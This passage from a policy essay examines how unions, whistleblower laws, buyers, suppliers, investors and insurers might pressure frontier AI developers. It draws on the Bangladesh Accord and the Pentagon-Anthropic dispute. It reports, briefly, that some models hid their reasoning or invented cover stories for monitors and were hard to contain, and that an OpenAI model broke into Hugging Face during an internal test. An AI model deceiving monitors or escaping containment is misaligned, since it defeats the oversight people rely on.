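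A third union, Prospect, reached an agreement in November to recruit at Google's British offices, including King's Cross, where DeepMind is based. The agreement does not let Prospect bargain for the members it recruits. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes the agreement to a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces.

### What American staff can bargain over

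In the United States, where most frontier developers are based, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires an employer to bargain with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The two sides may also discuss other lawful subjects, but either can refuse, and a union may not hold up an agreement by insisting on one.

A product's safety for outsiders generally falls into this optional group. In 1981 the Supreme Court listed "product type and design" among the business decisions that affect employment only indirectly. A union could ask for a month of tests on every model, but the company wouldn't have to discuss the request.

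Some working conditions also affect the public, and a union can insist on bargaining over those. Nurses negotiate over how many patients each of them looks after because it determines their workload, and patients benefit too. Testers could demand reasonable deadlines, adequate staffing, and a ban on disciplining anyone who reports a rushed test. These terms would create several of the conditions for honest testing, though they would not let testers veto a release.

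The Act also protects employees without a union when they act together over their own working conditions, but gives them much less protection when they act for someone else. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which applies the Act, ruled that the Act did not cover nursing home staff who had called a state hotline about the heat, because they were concerned for the residents and not for themselves. The board's majority changes with the presidency, so a later board could interpret the Act more broadly. Supervisors, and managers who help set company policy, have no right to unionise under the Act, and this may exclude some of the senior researchers who know most about a model.

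### Contracts that keep people quiet

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and never to mention that promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who would not sign, expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them.

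The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
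2. Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Let current and former staff discuss risks in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not punish people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

These commitments would also have been voluntary, so an employee who relied on them would have depended on the company to honor them even when she embarrassed it.

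Google DeepMind had a similar clause. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October 2026 over Google's military work, published the terms of her contract, which banned her for life from disparaging the company. On 5 November, IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that Google would free new employees from such restrictions but leave existing contracts unchanged. Within a day, a Google executive had told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Steinhorn reports that Google is now looking to amend the old contracts, but until it does, former employees have to rely on that promise.

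British law already makes such a clause void where it would prevent a protected disclosure, like a report to a regulator that a company is endangering people's safety. But few employees know exactly where that protection ends, and Liguori told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google" was different from the risk of losing her job. An employee may therefore stay silent because of a clause that the company could not enforce in court.

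### Three whistleblower laws

California's SB 53 protects staff at frontier developers who report that the company has broken the law's other requirements, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and show the reports to their directors every quarter. If an employee proves that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

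The protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier versions of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

Suppose an engineer who trains models learns that the safety team had four days to test a model instead of four weeks. SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover her because assessing risk isn't her job. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or her manager. If the company's safety framework promised four weeks of testing, the shorter test broke SB 53, and the older law covers her report. But if the framework promised tests only "where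 appropriate", she may know of a real danger but no breach, and SB 53 protects reports of that kind of danger only from employees who work on risk. Critics who call the protection illusory therefore go too far, but limiting SB 53's protection to those employees does the most damage where a framework is vague.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers many more people, including former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. A whistleblower can report to the company or directly to the authorities, and if her employer then punishes her, it must prove that it did so for another reason. She can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she has good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. However, enforcement depends on each member state's courts. An engineer in San Francisco can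 send evidence to the EU's AI Office, but a European court would have little power to get her job back.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support. It would cover employees and contractors nationwide and protect reports of a danger to public safety even if the company had broken no law. It would also stop employers from using contracts to sign these rights away. Congress does not appear to have passed it, so it is due to lapse in January with other pending bills.

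| | SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered?** | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Current, former and prospective staff, contractors and shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
| **What may they report?** | Breaches of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Breaches of federal law, substantial dangers to the public, and security lapses that could let foreigners steal AI |
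| **To whom?** | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers |
| **What can they win?** | A court order and legal fees | Compensation and other remedies under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

None of these laws would clearly have protected the sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that some thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources also said that the models had been hard to contain in tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or invented a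 cover story for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and the article does not give the number of employees who hold these views, so it is better evidence of a serious dispute than of a majority opinion.

SB 53 would protect a risk assessor in California if she took the same information to the attorney general, but not if she took it to a reporter. The federal bill has the same limit. European law would protect her for speaking to a journalist only if she could show imminent danger or meet one of its other conditions for going public. Officials can probably judge technical evidence better than reporters can, but this helps only if they have the staff to examine it and the power to act on it. SB 53 does not give them the power to block a model's release.

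### Are well-paid staff good guardians of the public?

Frontier developers pay many of their employees partly in shares, so employees lose money if a disclosure hurts the company. Steinhorn gives this as one reason unions are rare in the industry. Only 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% elsewhere. The prospect of losing money on their shares may also have helped turn OpenAI's staff against the board in 2023.

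The size of the loss depends on what an employee reveals. Suppose a researcher owns shares worth $3 million and will receive another $2 million over the next two years if she stays. If her disclosure lowers the company's value by 2%, her existing shares lose $60,000. If the company dismisses her for it, she also loses the $2 million. For a disclosure of this size, protection against retaliation matters far more than whether she owns shares. But suppose she revealed that the company's best model was too dangerous to sell, and the company lost 30% of its value. She would lose $900,000 even if she kept her job, so owning shares discourages her most when the danger is greatest.

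A reward can offset some of this. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. On a settlement as large as Vale's $55.9 million, the reward would be $5.6 million to $16.8 million. But the commission pays for evidence that a company misled investors. If a developer was open about a dangerous model, it would owe no penalty, and a whistleblower would get no reward.

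Employees also have ordinary interests. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition from 4,500 Google workers asking for protection from layoffs (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026). The request was reasonable, and far more people signed the petition than the letter about the Pentagon. A union might well choose job security over a longer test period if it had to pick one.

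The reply is that nobody else is as well placed, because employees see the tests, can understand the results and are hard to replace. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has had no layoffs in years. Kokotajlo and Liguori both put their beliefs ahead of large sums or legal safety, and most of the DeepMind union's demands have nothing to do with pay. Still, those demands mostly concern military work. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American staff worry more about AI's threat to humanity, so a union there might have different priorities. Staff can be useful witnesses without being impartial, because a regulator can check their evidence. Relying on them to decide what the company should do is riskier.

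### When AI does more of the research

Employees' bargaining power depends on how much the company would lose without them. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI developers "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant maintenance. In the earlier example of a developer with $20 billion in revenue, a strike that delayed a release by two weeks would cost about $38 million.

Now suppose AI does three-quarters of the research and keeps working during the strike. If the staff's work and the AI's work simply add together, a two-week strike delays the model by only half a week and costs the company about $9.5 million. But the staff may do a step that nobody can skip, such as deciding which experiments to trust. The strike then delays the model by the full two weeks, even if the staff do very little of the total work. In that case, the employees' power depends less on their share of the work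 than on whether the company can finish the model without them.

Automation may weaken the bargaining position of junior staff first. CLS Blue Sky Blog cites a Stanford report that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while senior jobs have held up. Organisers at DeepMind told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable too. A collective agreement signed while researchers are scarce could stay in force for a few years after they become easier to replace, but they would then have to renegotiate it from a weaker position.

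Automation would also leave fewer witnesses. If AI agents ran the tests and wrote up the results, perhaps only a few people would know that a test had failed, and managers could more easily guess which of them had reported it. Legal protection against retaliation does not depend on how hard an employee is to replace, so automation should weaken it less than it weakens the power to strike. A statute could also require a named employee to sign off every release, as an engineer signs off the plans for a bridge. The company would then need at least one person's consent no matter how much of the research AI did, and that employee would need strong protection if they refused.

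## Pressure from buyers, suppliers, investors and insurers

Employees can see a danger and still have no power to stop it. On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in the walls of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh. A bank on a lower floor sent its staff home. Managers of the garment factories upstairs ordered their workers back the next morning, and some threatened to withhold pay. The building collapsed soon after work began, killing over 1,100 garment workers and injuring more than 2,000, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*.

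The factories made clothes for foreign brands. The brands didn't employ the workers, but they could ruin a factory by ordering elsewhere. Within weeks, unions had persuaded dozens of brands to sign a contract that specified when they would have to take their orders elsewhere.

### How the Bangladesh Accord worked

The contract was the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which initially ran for five years. International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* lists its first signatories as 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations (IndustriALL and UNI) and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed. The Accord worked in six steps:

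1. Each brand disclosed which Bangladeshi factories it bought from.
2. Engineers who answered to the Accord, and not to a brand or a factory owner, inspected each factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards.
3. The Accord published the findings and a repair plan with deadlines.
4. The owner carried out the repairs. Brands had to make sure that the owner could afford them, for instance by paying more for clothes or arranging a loan.
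5. If an owner still refused after warnings, every signatory had to stop buying from that factory.
6. If a brand broke its side of the agreement, the unions could take it to binding arbitration, and national courts could enforce the award.

Brands had far more power together than any had alone. Suppose a factory makes a profit of $500,000 a year and needs $200,000 of repairs. If a brand that buys a tenth of its output leaves, the owner loses roughly $50,000 a year and may accept that. If brands that buy 80% of the output leave together, the owner loses about $400,000 a year. Owners could see the threat was real because the Accord published a list of non-compliant suppliers, as Just Style notes.

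The unions used arbitration twice, bringing cases against two fashion brands in 2016. The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety* reports that one brand was accused of delaying repairs to life-threatening hazards. The tribunal in The Hague unanimously let the complaints proceed, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord's binding arbitration process scores legal win*, and both brands settled before it could rule. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, about $13,000 for each, and another $300,000 into a union fund for supply-chain workers, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). These were small sums for a global brand, and the settlements kept both companies' names secret. But the unions did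 get the brands to pay, and few voluntary codes have given workers' representatives any way to do that.

Factories have finished most of the repairs. The RMG Sustainability Council (2026), which took over the inspections in 2020, reported that by the end of June its inspectors had found 156,325 hazards at 1,773 ready-made garment factories and had verified the repair of 81%. About 30,000 repairs were still unverified, though more than a third of all the hazards were found after the initial inspections. The International Accord counts differently and had recorded 297,126 findings by the end of September, also with an 81% repair rate. The covered factories employ 2.8 million people and supply 248 brands.

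A long list of hazards can still omit an important one. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory the Accord had inspected, and killed 13 people. The inspections had not covered boilers, which the Accord added later.

The Accord's effect is hard to isolate because nobody ran a controlled trial, and in the same period the government raised the minimum wage and brands became warier of small subcontractors. The nearest thing to a trial is an experiment by the economist Laura Boudreau with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a parallel scheme that Walmart, Gap and other North American brands set up without unions as signatories. Among 84 factories, she randomly chose those where the brands would enforce an existing Bangladeshi law requiring joint safety committees of workers and managers. Compliance improved and safety rose slightly, with no sign that workers lost pay or jobs.

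Brands each paid up to $500,000 a year to run the Accord but did not bear most of the cost. Factory owners paid for much of the repair work. The labour scholar Mark Anner credited the Accord with making buildings safer, but found that the prices brands paid to Bangladeshi factories fell by about 13% in the years after the collapse. Owners challenged the Accord in court, and it eventually had to hand its local operations to the council, where owners sit alongside brands and unions. The Daily Star points out that the council cannot legally force brands to stop buying from a factory that makes no progress. Brands are now required to do so under the International Accord, a separate contract with the unions that took effect in September 2021. The contract also includes an optional, streamlined form of arbitration, according to the International Accord's *Agreement on new, expanded Accord*.

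### What ordinary factory audits miss

Brands had sent auditors to factories for years before Rana Plaza. In August 2012 Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, obtained a certificate under a respected voluntary standard. Three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Auditors usually kept their reports confidential, and a brand that received a bad one had no duty to act on it.

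An audit's findings can also depend on who pays the auditor. A study of nearly 17,000 factory audits found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid them. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became far less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Under the White House accord, developers choose and pay their own auditors, much as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment.

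### Due diligence laws

The Accord covered one industry in one country. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply some of the same ideas to every company. Under the principles, a company should look for harm to people in its own operations and business relationships, prevent or reduce that harm, check whether its measures work and report on them. The principles are not legally binding, but several European countries have since turned parts of them into due diligence laws.

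Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act has applied since 2023 and now covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. They must examine their own business and their direct suppliers, but must examine indirect suppliers only if they have specific reason to suspect a violation. A federal agency can fine the largest companies up to 2% of their turnover. In September 2025 the government proposed to abolish the reporting duty and reserve fines for serious violations.

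The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive entered into force in July 2024. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it included a common rule on civil liability that would have made it easier for victims to seek compensation. The EU postponed the directive in 2025 and cut it back in February 2026. ESG Today's *EU States Give Final Approval to Omnibus Package to Cut Sustainability Reporting* reports that the final cuts went much further than the European Commission had first proposed. The common liability rule is gone, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover. The directive had covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. It now covers those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. Companies don't have to comply until July 2029, according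 to To Vima.

The largest AI developers will probably still fall under the directive. Reed Smith explains that the only test for companies from outside the EU is turnover of more than €1.5 billion in the EU, with no minimum number of employees. A developer with worldwide sales of €20 billion would be covered if more than 7.5% of those sales were in the EU.

These developers will have to consider the people who label their data. In January 2023 *Time* reported that an outsourcing firm in Kenya had paid workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. A company covered by the directive would have to look for such harm and try to end it. But the amended directive lets companies focus on the most likely or most severe harms and limits how much information they can request, so a developer might never examine a small labelling firm.

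The directive does much less about harm that a model causes. It covers a company's own operations, its suppliers, and the distribution, transport and storage of its products, but not what customers do with them. A developer might therefore have to find out what a labeller in Nairobi earns, but not whether its model could help someone make a weapon. The UN principles also cover harm directly linked to a company's products, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring them.

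Due diligence laws can also reach developers indirectly. If a large German carmaker buys access to a model, the developer becomes one of its direct suppliers, and the carmaker has to consider working conditions at the developer. It could ask for evidence about how data labellers are treated and add requirements to the contract.

### Chips and computing power

Frontier developers' suppliers, business customers, investors and insurers could also set conditions without any such law. The table shows what each could demand, whether it has demanded it, and what it would give up by insisting.

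| | What it could demand | Has it done so? | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip makers** | Evidence of safety tests before delivery | No known case | Sales, and some of the value of its stakes in developers |
| **Cloud providers** | The same, with a right to suspend service | No known case over a frontier developer's tests | Revenue, and some of the value of its stakes |
| **Large customers** | Test results, audits, notice of incidents, compensation | Mostly over security and copyright | Use of a leading model |
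| **Governments as buyers** | Security checks, tests, and stricter or looser limits on use | Yes, in both directions | Use of a leading model |
| **Investors** | Reports, board seats, conditions on new money | Rarely over safety | Part of their returns |
| **Insurers** | Audits and safeguards in exchange for cover | A few; others exclude AI | Premiums |

Nvidia, the leading chip designer, signed the White House accord but has not said that it would refuse to sell chips to a company that broke it. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it would be pressuring companies it partly owns. Developers have some alternatives, because Google and Amazon design their own chips. InterCapital estimates that Anthropic has committed about $145 billion to computing power using chips from all three designers. Switching would take time, though, because engineers have to adapt their software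 to each design.

Cloud providers could act faster by suspending a service that a developer already uses, as they have done to other customers. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Neither customer was nearly as valuable to its provider as a frontier developer is.

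Amazon and Google are both Anthropic's largest investors and its largest "revenue counterparties" (PitchBook, 2026). Anthropic has reportedly committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*) over ten years (InterCapital), an average of at least $10 billion a year. The value of Amazon's Anthropic shares is also at risk. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) quotes Amazon reporting a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from those shares. A provider with this much at stake has a reason to prevent problems with its customer's models, but an even stronger reason not to delay them.

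Some suppliers are direct rivals of the developers they supply. Anthropic reportedly pays Elon Musk's xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power. According to InterCapital, either side can leave what appears to be the same contract with 90 days' notice. xAI could therefore threaten to withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing power. If it cited safety, outsiders would have trouble telling whether that was the real reason.

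### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

Governments already use their purchases to set standards. The US Department of Defense vetted Anthropic for 18 months before the company could support classified projects. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the main source for what followed.

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

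That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree, or he would either declare it a risk to the military supply chain or consider using an emergency law to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

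Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the orders, and one partner switched to a rival's model to keep working on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration.

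Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the orders in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott it. She added that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

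In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the second label, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against military procurement during a war, according to MeriTalk. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority found that the department acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's opinions. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because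 in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the president.

The contract gave the department little leverage. It was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue if the $4.8 billion that Augment reports for the first quarter is typical. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Nearly all of the pressure therefore came from the department's threat to Anthropic's other business. Judge Lin found much of that threat illegal, and an ordinary customer could not make it.

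Hegseth's side has a serious argument that a company selling to the military should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The majority in Washington also worried that a model might shut down in the middle of an operation. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and claimed only the right not to sell a product for work the product could not do safely. Both positions leave the limits on use to negotiation between a company and an official, although Congress could set them by law.

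The dispute is discouraging for anyone who hopes that buyers will make developers more careful. The largest buyer in the country used its power to press for the removal of two safety limits, and rivals were ready to take the work. Google agreed to "any lawful purpose" terms two months later. But a developer with a model that others can't match has some power to refuse. Anthropic kept its limits, and by April officials were discussing its new model Mythos with the company while the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use it.

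### What investors and insurers want

Frontier developers need enormous sums from investors, but the founders of Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX can usually outvote those investors. Investors can still attach conditions to new funding, or sue if a company misleads them about safety. So far, they have mostly asked for things other than safety. In 2024, for example, a union proposal for a report on Apple's use of AI failed at the company's annual meeting with 37.5% of the vote, a high share for such a proposal.

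A diversified pension fund has more reason to care about harm to others. Suppose it owns 1% of a developer worth $1.5 trillion and 1% of other companies worth $50 trillion in total. If a delay for safety tests lowers the developer's value by 2%, the fund loses $300 million. If the tests also prevent an expected loss of 0.1% across the other companies, they save the fund an expected $500 million. The fund should vote for the delay, while Amazon, which has far more of its money in one developer, might not. But such funds can't outvote the founders, and no one can estimate the 0.1% with confidence.

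Insurers have a better record of making companies careful. In the nineteenth century, American insurers sent engineers to inspect steam boilers and refused to cover dangerous ones. They later paid for laboratories that tested electrical equipment. The same approach could work for AI. If better tests cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim from 2% to 1%, the insurer's expected yearly payments fall by $10 million, and it can cut the premium by up to that much. AIUC, the startup whose audit framework the White House signatories could use, also arranges insurance for AI agents that pass its audits.

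Many insurers are instead moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, whose standard wording most American insurers rely on, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Its definition covers any machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The main exclusion removes cover for injury and property damage arising from such systems. By July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, according to Carrier Management (2026). The insurer Berkley went further with an AI exclusion it calls "absolute" (Jones Day, 2026).

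Insurers have only partly retreated from covering AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which leaves customers and insurers to argue over claims. Fenwick compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded hacking from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for it. Insurers that sell separate AI policies would have to decide which safeguards to require. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for government policy to help such a market grow, mainly so that a lack of cover doesn't slow the use of AI.

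The exclusions apply mostly to businesses that use AI, but some of the pressure may pass to developers. A hospital without cover for a model's mistakes has good reason to ask the developer to pay for them. Anthropic's prospectus discloses that the company has given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

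Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. That limited capacity restricts what insurers can do about the worst risks. If a developer has $1 billion of cover and its model causes $100 billion of damage, the insurer pays only $1 billion, so the premium reflects a hundredth of the harm. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. It made operators buy as much private insurance as they could get and later required them to share the cost of any larger accident, but it also capped their total liability. A comparable law for AI would give insurers a reason to inspect every developer, but the public would bear any damage above the cap.

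### Where leverage remains

| | Bangladesh Accord | EU due diligence directive | A customer's contract with a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom does it bind?** | Brands that signed, and factories through their orders | Very large companies that operate or sell in the EU | The developer that signed |
| **What do they owe?** | Repairs to listed hazards by set dates | A search for harm, and steps to prevent and end it | Whatever the customer could negotiate |
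| **Who can detect a breach?** | Independent engineers and workers | National authorities, unions and campaign groups | The customer, if it has a right to audit |
| **Who decides?** | A joint committee, then arbitrators | National authorities and courts | A court or arbitrator |
| **What follows?** | Lost orders for factories, payments by brands | Orders, and fines of up to 3% of turnover | Compensation or a lost contract |

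Frontier developers are closer to the clothing brands than to the garment factories, because they are few, famous and hard to replace. Like the factories, they sell to larger groups of customers who might demand safety. But a brand that dropped one factory could find another among well over a thousand. With only about a dozen frontier developers, a customer that leaves one may have to buy from a rival that skipped the same tests.

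The most useful precedent is therefore the unions' power over the garment brands. The unions weren't customers, but they got the brands to sign a contract. The brands signed only after the Rana Plaza collapse killed more than a thousand people, when they needed to show that they were doing something. The contract let the unions go to arbitration even after public attention faded. The six companies that signed the White House accord could make a similar contract with an independent group, which could take them to arbitration if they failed to hire an auditor or ignored the auditor's findings. They wouldn't need Congress for that, but none has offered to do it.

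Developers could protect data labellers by using the same kind of power the brands have. Labelling firms are numerous and fairly easy to replace, so a few developers acting together could require all of them to provide decent pay and psychological care, under terms that unions could enforce.

Some customers do have leverage over the models themselves. Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion, and a customer that accounts for 1% of it would cancel if it learned that the developer had skipped a promised test. The developer would risk losing $200 million a year in sales. Skipping the test gained it about $38 million in the earlier example, so the threat would deter it if the chance of discovery exceeded 19%. Few customers are that large, but a group of banks or hospitals could ask every developer for the same evidence. If at least one developer agreed, no member would have to switch to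 a less careful supplier. The group would need legal advice, since competition law restricts joint boycotts. Governments that buy AI for public services could coordinate more easily.

Buyers would mostly ask for what protects them. A bank wants a model that doesn't leak its data or make costly errors, and testing for those faults also benefits the bank's customers. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a virus. The brands similarly ignored the danger to other companies' workers, usually until campaigners made this costly for them. A public buyer can consider the wider danger, but it may have other priorities, as the Pentagon did.

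Customers also have no contract covering a model that a developer uses only internally. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test was unreleased, so no buyer could have cancelled an order for it. A cloud provider or an insurer could have more influence, because a developer needs computing power and may want insurance before it has anything to sell. Either could require notice of dangerous tests and a working way to stop them. The insurer would have the clearer motive because it would have to pay if a test went wrong, while the cloud provider might have a conflicting interest as a part-owner of the developer.
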